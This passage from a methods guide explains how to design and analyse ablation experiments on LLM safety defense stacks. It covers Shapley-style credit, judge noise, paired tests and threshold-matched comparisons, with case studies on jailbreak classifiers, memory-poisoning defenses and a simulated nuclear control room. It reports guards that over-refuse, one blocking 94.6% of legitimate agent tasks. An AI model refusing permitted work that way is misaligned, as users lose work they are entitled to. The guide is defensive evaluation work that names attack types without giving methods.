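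For a team that wants to retire one of two duplicate filters, the right estimate of that filter's effect is zero. The Shapley value would credit each filter with half of their joint effect, which matches neither the effect of removing one nor that of removing both. Its sign can also fail to match that of the removal effect. In *Dimensions of Power*, Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) construct a three-player game in which one player adds a point when alone and subtracts a point when joining the other two, yet all three Shapley values are zero. They prove that the signs must match if adding a player always increases the total, a condition that task completion in PACE does not meet.

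The components with the highest credits also don't always make the best stack. If a fourth layer that stops 9 other attacks is added to the three identical filters, each filter has a Shapley value of 10 and the fourth layer has a value of 9. But two filters together stop 30 attacks, while one filter and the fourth layer stop 39. *How Jailbreak Attacks Inform Safety Alignment* (2026) used Shapley values to rank jailbreak attacks by how much they help developers make a system safer, and similarly found that the highest-ranked attacks did not necessarily form the best set.

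### When a total has to be shared out

Sometimes, however, the shares have to add up to a fixed total, as when a company splits a budget among the teams that maintain its safeguards. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) describes such a case in training, where several LLM agents work on one task and must share the system's single reward. Wang and Jia make the same distinction, and consider efficiency unnecessary when people only need a ranking or when the outcome has no direct link to money.

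Counting which layer issued each refusal is an unreliable way to divide the credit. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, found that one guardrail's share of refusals ranged from 0% to 99% depending on what it was given to read. A layer's share of refusals also doesn't measure its share of the harm prevented.

A team can also raise its Shapley credit by duplicating its own component. Suppose two teams run identical filters that stop the same 30 attacks, so each gets 15 points. If one team installs a second copy of its filter, each of the three filters gets 10 points, and that team's share rises to 20 although the stack stops no more attacks. The Owen value, which Naudot and colleagues describe, prevents this by dividing the total among groups first and then within each group. With each team as a group, both teams again get 15 points, and the two copies get 7.5 each. The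 company has to fix the groups beforehand, because different groupings produce different credits.

### Estimates from sampled subsets

If a stack has too many subsets of components to test, a team can estimate Shapley values by adding the components one at a time in a random order, recording the safety gain from each, and averaging each component's gains over many such orders.

Banzhaf values are easier to estimate. For every run, the team switches each component on or off by a coin toss. A component's estimate is the average result of the runs with it minus the average result of the runs without it, so every run counts toward every component's estimate. Wang and Jia prove that, within a family of measures that includes the Shapley value and removal loss, only the Banzhaf value allows this kind of reuse. They also prove that its rankings withstand the most noise in the worst case. They ranked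 training images by Shapley value in five runs that differed only in random seed, and the rankings had an average correlation of about 0.04.

The choice of outcome measure can still change a Banzhaf ranking. *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable* (2025) found that Banzhaf rankings were much more stable than Shapley rankings when the scoring of very small subsets changed, but about as unstable as Shapley rankings under two other scoring changes.

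If each configuration takes substantial resources to test, a team can also use earlier results to choose the next one. *SkillShapley* (Liu, Zhang et al., 2026) does this to estimate the value of each step in an agent's written instructions. The method looks for untested configurations that differ by one step from several tested ones, and favors those where the estimates are most uncertain. This selective sampling biases the estimates, so the researchers recommend using them to rank steps, not as exact values.

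## Repeated runs, noise and the division of a run budget

Every main effect, removal loss and Shapley value comes from measured success rates, and a second run of the same experiment would produce slightly different ones. In an LLM safety evaluation, the differences have five main sources:

| Source | What varies | What reduces the noise |
|---|---|---|
| **Attacks** | Which attacks are in the test set | More attacks of separate origin |
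| **Responses** | The model's answer to identical input | More attacks, or more attempts per attack |
| **Wording** | The phrasing of a safety prompt or of the judge's instructions | Several wordings |
| **Judge** | Who decides whether an attack succeeded, and how consistently | Several judges, or repeated verdicts |
| **Served model** | The version the provider is running | Testing all configurations in the same period |

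### Judges, wordings and responses

The judge is usually another LLM. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had three judge models score 141 responses that four chatbots had written to 36 safety prompts, varied the wording of the judges' instructions, and repeated the calls. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average safety score. Judges' disagreements about particular responses added 16.7%, and their different reactions to the wording added 12.4%. Differences among responses contributed 20.8%, while wording by itself and repeated calls each contributed less than 0.5%.

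These shares depend on the size of the test. Averaging over 141 responses divides the variance between responses by 141, but averaging over three judges divides the variance between judges by only three. Messing turns this into a method for dividing a budget. Without the interactions, which the full version includes, the formula is

variance of the average = V(item)/n + V(wording)/w + V(judge)/m + V(repeat)/(n·w·m·r)

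for n items, w wordings, m judges and r repeats. A team estimates the four variances from a small pilot, then calculates the error of any proposed division before paying for it. In the safety data, moving from one judge and one wording to three of each, with no repeats, reduced the standard error by 49% for nine times as many calls. Five wordings, three judges and eight repeats cost 120 times as many calls as the simplest design and reduced the error by only another 5%.

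The best way to divide a run budget differs between tests. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that needs no judge, differences among questions made up about 80% of the variance. For this test, the method allocates calls to new questions first, then to other wordings once the questions run out. Asking each question three times instead gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error for the same number of calls.

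Messing's responses were fixed, so the 43.8% doesn't show how variation from judging compares with variation from response sampling. Shaik, Picanço Lima Gomes and colleagues (2026) measured both in *Office Comprehension Benchmark*, using questions about office documents. They collected three sets of answers from each of three AI products, and a panel of three judges graded every set three times. Scores had a standard deviation of 0.25 to 0.45 percentage points between sets of answers and 0.15 to 0.18 between gradings of the same set. For that benchmark, collecting more answers is a better use of money than grading the same ones again.

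The two results are compatible because Shaik and colleagues never changed the panel. Their judging noise reflects only how inconsistent the panel was with itself, and a different panel might have shifted every score. Their judges also had the easier task of checking whether an answer contained a specific claim.

A single judge can be much less consistent. For each of 29 tasks, Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two older OpenAI models 50 times which of two answers was better. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the majority verdict. The median was 4% to 6%, but more than a quarter of the tasks had rates above 20%. A majority of 11 votes matched the 50-vote verdict 95% of the time. Yagubyan chose pairs of answers that were similar in quality, so the average probably overstates how inconsistently a judge would label clear refusals.

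Random reversals affect an ablation in a predictable way. If the judge reverses a share f of its verdicts, a true success rate p becomes

measured rate = f + (1 − 2f)p

At f = 13.6%, a 10-point effect shrinks to 7.3 points. At f = 2%, it is still 9.6 points, but a stack that stops every attack appears to let 2% through. Repeated verdicts correct this, and they needn't be spread evenly across responses. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (Saha, Wagde and Kveton, 2026) gave more calls to responses with more variable scores and reached the same worst-case error as an even split with almost half as many calls.

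Repeating a judge's verdicts doesn't correct for consistent strictness or leniency. *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) recommends rotating the judges so that each scores an equal share of the responses. With five judges and five models, a single randomly chosen judge disagreed with the full panel about the best model in 51% of resampled tests. Rotation reduced this to 20% with the same number of judge calls.

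Ablations are less exposed to this problem than leaderboards. If a strict judge adds 5 points to ASR in every configuration, that offset cancels when the team subtracts one configuration's ASR from another's. But a judge's effect on scores doesn't cancel if it depends on which components are present. For example, a safety prompt might make the model give partial answers with warnings, which one judge counts as refusals and another as successful attacks. A team that rotates judges should therefore assign the same judge to a given attack in every configuration, so that the constant offsets cancel and the component-dependent effects average out across judges.

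### Why repeats cannot replace new attacks

Suppose a team makes k attempts with each of n attacks. Let A be the variance between attacks in their true probability of success, and R the average variance between attempts with the same attack. As Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explains for test questions,

variance of the measured rate = (A + R/k) / n

More attempts per attack reduce only the second term. With 100 attacks, ten attempts each and a true ASR of 10%, the standard error is 0.95 points if every attack has a 10% chance of working on each attempt, because all the variance is then between attempts. If ten attacks always work and 90 never do, the standard error is 3 points. Repeating the test with the same attacks would then give the same result every time, and the team could easily conclude that its estimate had no error. Maiorano's scanner runs were of this kind, with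 ten identical results from fixed probes.

With a fixed total of N attempts, the variance is (kA + R)/N, so one attempt per attack is best if new attacks are free. If producing a new attack costs as much as c attempts, minimizing the variance for a given total cost gives

best k = √(c · R/A)

If success probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, R is twice A. In that case, if adding an attack uses as much of the budget as 20 attempts, it is worth making about six attempts per attack. In an ablation, one "attempt" means one run in every configuration, and A and R refer to the differences between configurations.

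Repeated runs often help more when comparing two configurations than when scoring one. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of models on the same questions and found that the variation between answers to the same question typically exceeded the variation between questions. The same questions tend to be hard for two similar models, so much of the variation between questions cancels in the comparison. Two configurations of one stack should be at least as similar as two such models, unless a component acts only on certain attacks. Wang's data come from tests with correct answers, so a team should compare the two kinds of variation in its own pilot.

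Some published error bars reflect only the variation between repeated runs. The leaderboard intervals for Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of coding agents, are calculated from reruns of the same 89 tasks. Messing reanalyzed 17 models and found that these intervals separated four of the 16 pairs of models with neighboring ranks. When Messing also included variation between tasks and between the programs that run the agents, the intervals separated none of the pairs. The intervals in Shaik and colleagues' study also reflect only the variation between repeated answers to the same questions.

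A team could remove response noise by setting the model's temperature to zero, so that it always chooses the most likely next word. Miller advises against this because it changes the system under test and can increase the variation between questions. For example, two attacks that normally work 40% and 60% of the time might instead work 0% and 100% of the time.

### Pairing configurations on the same attacks

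If every configuration faces the same attacks, the team can pair the results and analyze the difference for each attack instead of comparing two averages. The variance of the difference between two results is the sum of their variances minus twice their covariance, so pairing reduces noise whenever the same attacks tend to succeed in both configurations. Wang estimates that, without pairing, two typical models must differ by 11 points on HumanEval, a set of 164 coding problems, to be distinguishable. Pairing reduces this to 8 points, and averaging many answers per problem as well reduces it to between 2 and 4.

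For one yes-or-no result per attack, the usual paired method is McNemar's test. Suppose a team tries 1,000 attacks on the four-cell stack with the classifier on, first without the safety prompt and then with it. ASR falls from 10% to 8%:

| | Succeeds with the prompt | Fails with the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| **Succeeds without the prompt** | 65 | 35 |
| **Fails without the prompt** | 15 | 885 |

The 65 attacks that succeed both times and the 885 that fail both times carry no information about which configuration is better. If the prompt did nothing, the other 50 would split about evenly. McNemar's statistic is

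(35 − 15)² / (35 + 15) = 8.0

which gives a p-value of about 0.005. Treating the two configurations as separate samples gives a p-value of 0.12 for the same data. The gain costs nothing except a record of each attack's result. Attacks that a search tailors to each configuration cannot be paired this way, although the harmful requests behind them can be.

Deciding whether to retire a component requires a different test. A p-value above 0.05 for the removal loss doesn't show that the component is useless, because a small study can produce one even for a valuable component. Krishnamachari recommends setting a margin for acceptable loss beforehand and checking whether the whole confidence interval is below it. In the example, the paired 95% interval for the prompt's removal loss is 0.6 to 3.4 points. A team that had decided to accept a loss of up to 3 points would have to keep the prompt or test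 more attacks.

### Near-duplicate attacks

McNemar's test assumes that the attacks are independent. Attack collections often contain many versions of a few templates, and a component that stops one version usually stops the others. If each template has m versions and the results within a template have a correlation of ρ, the standard error grows by a factor of

√(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If the 1,000 attacks were ten versions each of 100 templates, with ρ = 0.3 for the differences, the factor would be 1.9. The test would be about as informative as one with 270 independent attacks, and the prompt's 2-point effect would no longer be statistically significant.

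Real adjustments can be larger. On a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that clustered standard errors, which allow for related questions, were three times as large as ordinary ones. The test was therefore only as precise as one with about 1,000 independent questions. The bootstrap is an alternative that draws many new samples from the data to see how much the result varies. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) draws whole questions with all their paraphrases, because drawing single paraphrases would treat them as independent.

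The same paper compares a model with itself, where the true difference is zero. A team can do this with its full stack by running it twice under different labels. If the analysis often finds a significant difference, the error bars are too small or something changed between the runs.

### Run order, blocks and many comparisons

Suppose a team tests every configuration without the safety prompt in one week and every configuration with it in the next. If the provider updates the model in between and ASR falls by 3 points, the team will attribute the drop to the prompt. Krishnamachari recommends running the configurations in random order, which prevents a steady drift from lining up with any one component. Krishnamachari also recommends blocking, which means grouping runs that share a condition, such as the day or the model version, and comparing configurations only within each group.

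The simplest plan is to test every configuration in each block on a share of the attacks. If only half of the 16 configurations of a four-component stack fit into one day, the team can run those with an even number of components on the first day and the rest on the second. A shift between days that affects all configurations equally is then confounded only with the four-way interaction. The team should also log the model version and repeat the full stack in each block. If an update changes how well a component works, the two versions need separate estimates.

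A full factorial experiment with four components estimates 15 effects. If none were real and the team tested each at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive would be about 54%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so it accepts an effect only if its p-value is below 0.33%. The less strict Benjamini–Hochberg procedure ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no larger than its rank times 0.33%, and accepts that effect and all those ranked before it. This limits the expected share of false positives among the accepted effects to 5%.

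One analysis can handle both pairing and correction for multiple comparisons. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) fits a single statistical model with a fixed effect for each system and a random effect for each question or group of questions. Among six language models on 1,497 shared questions, claims that one model was better than another held up only when the analysis accounted for both pairing and multiple comparisons. An ablation can use the same method with configurations in place of language models. A team with one main question, such as whether it can retire the prompt, should name that comparison in advance and apply the correction only to the others.

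### Rare successes and zeros

If the true success rate is p, the probability that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with zero successes:

upper bound = −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

If none of n attempts succeeds, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the true ASR is about 3/n, which is 3% for 100 attempts and 0.3% for 1,000. Showing that ASR is below 0.1% at this confidence level takes about 3,000 attempts without a success. The upper end of a two-sided 95% interval is slightly higher, at about 3.7/n.

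Counting repeated runs as separate attacks can make this bound too low. In the LightRAG study, the retrieval filter and generation check together allowed none of 216 attacks, which gives a bound of 1.4%. But the 216 attacks were three runs of the same 72 attacked questions. If each attack always works or never works, n is 72 and the bound is 4.2%. The bound also applies only to attacks like those in the test.

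Components are hard to compare when few attacks succeed, because the precision of the comparison depends on the number of successes. Without pairing, a test at the 5% significance level with 80% power needs about 80 attempts per configuration to detect that a component halves ASR from 40% to 20%. It needs about 9,400 to detect a drop from 0.5% to 0.25%, which is another reason to use harder attacks.

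### The price of an interaction

In a factorial experiment with N attempts, a main effect has a standard error of 2σ/√N, where σ is the standard deviation of one attempt. An interaction is a difference of differences, which involves four averages, each over a quarter of the attempts, so its standard error is

√(4 · σ²/(N/4)) = 4σ/√N

This is twice as large, so an interaction the same size as the main effect takes four times as many attempts to detect. An interaction half the size of the main effect has to be measured twice as precisely again, which brings the total to 16 times. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, explains how this depends on the size of the interaction:

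| Interaction compared with the main effect | Attempts needed compared with the main effect |
|---|---|
| **Twice as large** | The same |
| **Equal** | 4 times |
| **Half as large** | 16 times |

The same rule applies to clinical trials. *Design, analysis and presentation of factorial randomised controlled trials* gives the required number of participants as 664 for an interaction of 0.6 standard deviations, 2,656 for 0.3 and 10,624 for 0.15.

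A study with an 80% chance of detecting a main effect has only a 10% chance of detecting an interaction half that size. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* adds that interaction estimates that reach significance in such a study are more than three times too large on average. A paper that reports only the significant interactions from a small ablation will therefore exaggerate them.

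Defense stacks often have larger interactions than that. In the four-cell example, the prompt's main effect is 11 points and its interaction with the classifier is 18, so detecting the interaction takes about 1.5 times as many attempts as detecting the main effect. But the interaction would be 15 points even if the layers failed independently, and detecting the remaining 3 takes roughly 50 times as many attempts as detecting the main effect. An ordinary ablation is therefore usually too small to show whether the layers fail together, though it can show that their gains aren't additive.

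### Dividing 16,000 attempts

Suppose a team has four components, a budget of 16,000 attempts and an ASR near 10% in every configuration. The variance of one attempt is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so σ is 0.3. If the attempts are independent, the standard errors are:

- **Full factorial, 16 configurations with 1,000 attempts each:** 2 × 0.3/√16,000, or 0.47 points for a main effect.
- **One at a time, 5 configurations with 3,200 attempts each:** √(2 × 0.09/3,200), or 0.75 points for each component.

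The factorial design could detect a main effect of 1.3 points with 80% probability, while the one-at-a-time plan would need an effect of 2.1 points to reach the same probability. For removal losses, the one-at-a-time plan is more precise than the factorial, which has a standard error of 1.34 points.

This calculation assumes that a new configuration costs nothing to set up. Testing a stack against an adaptive attacker breaks that assumption, because someone has to search for attacks that work on each configuration. If a search costs as much as 1,000 attempts, searching for attacks on 16 configurations uses up the entire budget. An eight-run fraction leaves 8,000 attempts for measurement, and a one-at-a-time plan leaves 11,000. The table shows the standard error of a component's effect, in points, for several search costs:

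| Search cost per configuration | Full factorial (16) | Half fraction (8) | One at a time (5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0 attempts** | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| **500 attempts** | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.82 |
| **1,000 attempts** | No budget left | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| **1,600 attempts** | Over budget | 1.06 | 1.06 |
| **1,900 attempts** | Over budget | 2.12 | 1.18 |

A fractional design saves money only when configurations have a substantial cost beyond their attempts. If that cost exceeds the cost of 1,600 attempts per configuration in this example, the one-at-a-time plan is more precise because it has the fewest configurations. The standard errors don't account for aliasing, which can bias a fractional design's estimates by more than the differences in the table.

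Linda Collins, John Dziak and Runze Li made the general version of this argument for behavioral research in 2009. They compared designs by how many participants and experimental conditions each needs, and advised researchers to choose based on the cost of each participant and condition. A full factorial saves participants but needs many conditions. In tests of AI defenses, attempts correspond to participants and configurations to conditions. A team that changes a system prompt through a setting can add configurations with almost no effort, so it has little reason to use a fractional factorial.

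### Retrained components

Some factors are slow to change even when each attempt is quick to run. A team can switch a safety prompt on or off in a second, but a new classifier or a new round of safety training may take days. The practical plan is to train each version a few times and run every combination of the quick-to-change factors on each trained model. Statisticians call this a split-plot design. The name comes from farming, where researchers applied treatments such as irrigation to whole fields and tested fertilizers on smaller plots within each field.

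Two training runs with the same data and settings produce slightly different models. Every attempt against one trained model shares that model's luck, so more attempts cannot average it out. If the luck has a standard deviation of τ and the team trains each of two versions t times, the variance of the retraining effect is

2τ²/t + 4σ²/N

Suppose τ is 1 point and N is 16,000. With two training runs per version, the standard error is 1.1 points, not the 0.47 that comes from treating all attempts as independent. Four trained models also give a poor estimate of τ, so the 95% interval is about ±4.8 points. Five training runs per version would narrow it to about ±1.8 points. Increasing the number of attempts to a million, still with two runs per version, would hardly narrow it. With only one run per version, the team cannot tell a better training method from a lucky run.

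Factors that can be changed without retraining don't have this problem. Each trained model runs both with and without the safety prompt, so random variation from training largely cancels in the comparison, and the prompt's main effect keeps its standard error of 0.47. The interaction between retraining and the prompt likewise keeps its standard error of 0.95. A team can therefore estimate how the new classifier changes the prompt's effect more precisely than it can estimate whether the new classifier is better.

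An attack search creates the same structure. If one search supplies the attacks for a configuration, all 1,000 later attempts depend on how well that search went. So the standard errors in the 16,000-attempt example are too low for an adaptive attacker, unless the team splits each search into several independent ones and measures how much their results differ.

### Screening before confirmation

A team can divide its run budget among more than one experiment. *Using the multiphase optimization strategy to adapt cognitive processing therapy (CPT MOST)* describes a framework that psychologists borrowed from engineering. It begins with a full or fractional factorial experiment to identify which parts of a treatment belong in the package. The aim is to get the most information from the available participants and money.

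The first stage can use a lenient significance level. *Factorial Designs Help to Understand How Psychological Therapy Works* describes a trial of seven therapy components that used 10% instead of 5%, to avoid discarding a component that works. The trial needed 632 participants to detect a small effect of each component, while seven separate experiments of that size would have needed 4,424. A lenient level also makes sense for safeguards, since wrongly discarding one is usually worse than testing a useless one again.

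With 16,000 attempts and configurations that are easy to set up, the team could use 4,000 attempts on an eight-run fraction, which gives each main effect a standard error of 0.95 points. At the 10% level, it would keep any component with an estimated effect above about 1.6 points. If one component's estimate fell below that, the team could use the other 12,000 attempts to compare the full stack with and without it. The standard error of that removal loss would be 0.55 points before pairing, compared with 0.75 in the one-at-a-time plan.

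The second stage needs new attacks, because reusing the old ones would carry over some of the chance that made a component look weak.

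## Repeating the ablation at other thresholds, with other attackers and on other models

Every effect so far was measured at particular thresholds, with a particular set of attacks and on one model. If any of these changes, a component's contribution can shrink, disappear or change sign. A team should therefore repeat at least its most important comparisons under other conditions.

### Comparison at equal refusal rates

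Any component that blocks requests lowers ASR, even if it blocks them at random. Suppose 20% of attacks succeed against a stack that refuses 1% of harmless requests. Adding a component that blocks a random 10% of requests lowers ASR to 18% and raises the false refusal rate to about 11%. With enough attacks, the 2-point drop would be statistically significant, even though the component blocks attacks and harmless requests at the same rate.

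A real detector can mislead in the same way. Suppose the stack's only detector scores each request from 0 to 100 and blocks it at 80 or above, and the team adds a second detector:

| Configuration | ASR | False refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| **Old detector, threshold 80** | 20% | 1% |
| **Old detector, threshold 80, plus new detector** | 12% | 4% |
| **Old detector alone, threshold 65** | 13% | 4% |

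At equal false refusal rates, the new detector removes 1 point more than the old one. It appears to remove 8, but the team could have removed 7 of those by lowering the old detector's threshold to 65, with the same number of refusals. The team should therefore weigh a gain of 1 point against the new detector's latency and price.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation*, compared guard models that check each step an agent plans. Under prompt injection, one guard cut ASR from 99.5% to 4.2%. Another, which they had trained to advise the agent on revising an unsafe plan, cut it to 6.1%. But with the first guard, the agent refused 94.6% of the tasks and completed the user's legitimate request in only 0.6%, compared with 13.9% and 61.6% with the second.

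Settings other than thresholds can also change how often a guard refuses. When Sun and colleagues let a guard model reason at length before each verdict, refusals of harmful tasks rose from 97.7% to 98.3%, and refusals of harmless tasks rose from 36.9% to 42.6%. These percentages are consistent with 176 tasks of each kind, which would mean the guard refused one more harmful task and ten more harmless ones. An ablation that used only harmful tasks would have shown a small improvement. Because the guard returns a decision without a score, researchers can't adjust a threshold to bring harmless refusals back to 36.9% and check whether reasoning also made the guard more accurate.

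### Threshold levels and retuning

Two levels are enough for a component that is either on or off, but a threshold needs at least three, because results can improve and then worsen as it rises. Suppose the old detector at a threshold of 50 has an ASR of 9% and a false refusal rate of 12%. If the team considers a percentage point of either equally bad, it can compare thresholds by the sum of the two rates, which is 21 at a threshold of 50, 17 at 65 and 21 at 80. Testing only 50 and 80 would suggest that the threshold doesn't matter.

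Other numerical settings can also work best at an intermediate value. *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes a probe whose scores the developers averaged over neighboring tokens during training. The probe's performance improved as they widened the averaging window to about 16 tokens and got worse beyond that. Comparing only no averaging and a very wide window could have missed most of the benefit.

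If a detector returns scores, the team can draw the full curve of ASR against false refusals from stored results. Comparing detectors by their full curves is safer than comparing them at single points because the curves can cross. One detector may catch more attacks at a false refusal rate of 0.1%, and another at 2%. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) plots a similar curve for two classifiers in sequence, with the error rate against the share of inputs that the first classifier passes to the second.

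Changing one component can also make the other thresholds wrong, because all layers share one limit on false refusals. Suppose the team could lower an input filter's threshold to stop 30 more attacks, but cause 10 more false refusals. It could also raise an output classifier's threshold to avoid 10 false refusals, but let through 12 more attacks. Making both changes stops 18 more attacks with no net increase in false refusals. But if a new layer already stops 25 of the 30, making both changes lets through 7 more attacks than it stops. A fair comparison therefore requires retuning the whole stack both with and without the new layer, and testing each version on requests that the team did not use for tuning.

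### Two generations of Constitutional Classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a defense that Anthropic built against requests for help with weapons. The researchers wrote a "constitution" of permitted and restricted topics and had language models turn it into training examples for two classifiers. One reads the user's input, and the other scores the answer as the model writes it and can cut it off.

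Adding the prototype's parts cumulatively lowered the attack success rate from about 16% for a model without safety training to 14% with safety training, 2% with the input classifier added and 0.5% with both classifiers. The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so these figures don't show what the classifiers would contribute at an acceptable refusal rate.

For a later version, Sharma and colleagues tried many pairs of thresholds and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks within set limits on false refusals. One limit allowed an increase of at most 0.5 percentage points on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs. This version reduced jailbreak success from 86% to below 5%, raised refusals on live traffic by 0.38 percentage points and used 23.7% more compute. They also varied the size of the classifiers, the amount of training data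 and the number of ways they altered the training examples. Detection generally improved with each. They held the false-positive rate fixed, so the gains cannot be explained by the classifiers blocking more harmless requests.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* compares four later systems. The exchange classifier reads the answer together with the question, the cascade puts a cheaper classifier in front of it, and the production version uses a probe as the first stage. A vulnerability is an attack that obtained detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions:

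| System | Computing cost | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rebuilt earlier system** | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| **Exchange classifier** | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| **Two-stage cascade** | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| **Production version** | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The developers calibrated the first two systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, yet on live traffic one refused at almost twice the rate of the other, so equal refusals on one collection don't guarantee equal refusals elsewhere. A probe calibrated to the same 0.1% also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did. Refusals fell from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the table shows that the rebuilt earlier system refused only 0.073%, which is much closer to the new figure.

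The rows differ in more than the classifiers. The protected model changed twice, and before testing the cascade, Anthropic replaced half of the forbidden questions and changed the rewards for attackers. The cascade reduced compute by a factor of 5.4 relative to the exchange classifier, but a newer classifier model alone accounted for a factor of 3, leaving a factor of about 1.8 for the routing and everything else. Attackers found 13, 2, 5 and 1 vulnerabilities, in table order, but no two of the four rates differ significantly.

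The smaller ablations isolate individual effects better. The developers trained probes with and without two changes to the training method, in all four combinations, and calibrated each probe to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. They then tested the probes on about 7,000 stored exchanges from human attackers whose work they had never used for training. Each change alone lowered ASR, and both together lowered it most. The earlier finding that a probe and a small separate classifier complement each other comes from the same exchanges. The developers chose the weights for each combination of detectors on the test data, which favors combinations over single detectors. Equal weights performed almost as well for the probe and classifier, so the bias is probably small.

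### The cost of stacked defenses on harmless tasks

Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, tested combinations of 15 defenses and recommended three stacks. They then tried these on two newer models, using 250 harmless prompts chosen to resemble dangerous ones. Without defenses, neither model had any of these prompts rejected:

| Stack and model | Reduction in ASR | Harmless prompts refused | Change in answer quality |
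|---|---|---|---|
| **Two guards, GPT-5.4 mini** | 90.4% | 1.2% | −6.3% |
| **Four guards, GPT-5.4 mini** | 92.3% | 8.0% | −1.9% |
| **Five guards and a safety prompt, GPT-5.4 mini** | 100% | 7.6% | +1.4% |
| **Two guards, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite** | 84.8% | 1.2% | −10.1% |
| **Four guards, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite** | 96.1% | 7.2% | −2.5% |
| **Five guards and a safety prompt, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite** | 96.3% | 8.0% | −0.5% |

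Answer quality is how often a judge model preferred the system's answers over a reference model's on ordinary questions. The two-guard stack looks least harmful to usefulness when measured by refusals and most harmful when measured by answer quality, so a team needs to test on harmless tasks that resemble its own traffic. Luo and Han tested only complete stacks on these models, so the effect of each component on refusals and answer quality is unknown.

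Bhowmik (2026), in *The Price of Safety*, measured components singly and together. The study covers defenses against memory poisoning, in which an attacker gets an agent to store false information that it later retrieves as fact. A sanitizer looks for suspicious phrases, and a provenance check blocks text that did not come from the user. An anomaly detector uses a language model to screen each message before storage, and a reranker uses one to judge each retrieved memory. The agent answered 255 questions about five long, harmless conversations, and Bhowmik ran each configuration three times:

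| Defense | Change in accuracy, in points | Extra tokens | Harmless content blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sanitizer** | +0.7 | 0% | None |
| **Provenance check** | +0.8 | 0% | None |
| **Anomaly detector** | +4.7 | 1.5% | 0.4% of messages |
| **Reranker** | +0.6 | 3.0% | 2.2% of memories |
| **All four** | +4.7 | 4.5% | 0.4% of messages, 1.3% of memories |

The extra token use adds up, but no defense measurably reduced accuracy, alone or in the stack. The 95% intervals extend 2.4 to 4.6 points either way, so a loss of a point or two could have gone undetected. Bhowmik does not count the 4.7-point gain as a benefit, because blocking even one message changes what the agent stores afterward, and accuracy on a single conversation varied by up to 9 points between memory stores when nothing was blocked. The provenance check showed no drawback, but this is weak evidence because the conversations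 did not record where messages came from, so the check had nothing to block.

Accuracy also did not show how often the reranker withheld information. It removed at least one memory on 14.9% of the questions, and in an audit of 50 removals, the content justified only two. Twenty-six removed a relevant memory, but only three of those turned a correct answer into a wrong one.

The reranker initially failed on every question because it expected direct access to the memory store, but each defense in the stack wrapped the next one. The failure caused a crash, and Bhowmik fixed it before the reported runs, but a similar fault would be easy to miss in other experiments. If the reranker had failed silently, the stack's measured overhead would have been too low, and the reranker would have appeared to contribute nothing in a removal test. The study now includes a check that every defense returned exactly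 one verdict for each item it should have judged, which is worth adding to any ablation.

### The model as a factor

An earlier version of Bhowmik's study reported that the reranker lowered accuracy by 4.4 points. But that comparison also changed the model, because the undefended agent used a Gemini model while the configuration with the reranker used GPT-4o mini for both reranking and answering. Bhowmik later ran the undefended agent on GPT-4o mini as well. Changing the model alone lowered accuracy by 2.9 points, and adding the reranker lowered it by another 1.5, but neither change was distinguishable from zero.

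A team can instead vary the model deliberately to find out whether a component's effect carries over to other models. *NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) did this in a simulated nuclear control room, where five agents with different roles operate the plant. An attacker sends them messages over up to ten turns and sees some of the consequences after each turn. An attack succeeds if the simulator registers the loss of a critical safety function, such as reactor core cooling, so the result doesn't depend on a judge model.

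The experiment was a 2³ design, run once with GPT-5.4 mini in all five roles and once with Claude Haiku 4.5. The factors were a set of ten guardrail layers, a safety advisor (one of the five agents) and the starting condition, either normal operation or a small coolant leak. Each configuration faced about 72 attack sessions per model. The table shows how ASR changed when Lee and colleagues switched on all ten guardrails:

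| Condition | GPT-5.4 mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| **Normal, with advisor** | 18.1% to 1.4% (−16.7) | 33.3% to 43.1% (+9.8) |
| **Normal, no advisor** | 26.4% to 20.8% (−5.6) | 38.2% to 33.3% (−4.9) |
| **Leak, with advisor** | 40.3% to 29.2% (−11.1) | 33.3% to 33.3% (0.0) |
| **Leak, no advisor** | 23.6% to 29.2% (+5.6) | 40.8% to 44.4% (+3.6) |
| **All conditions** | 27.1% to 20.2% (−6.9) | 36.4% to 38.5% (+2.1) |

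The contrast in the first row is striking, but it is the largest of four. If the sessions are independent, the 95% interval for the change there is roughly −26 to −7 points for GPT and −6 to +26 for Claude. Averaged over all conditions, the two models' guardrail effects differ by 9 points, with an interval of about −2 to 20. The data show that the guardrails help GPT in at least one condition, but don't establish that they harm Claude. Lee and colleagues used one random seed and say the largest effects need confirmation.

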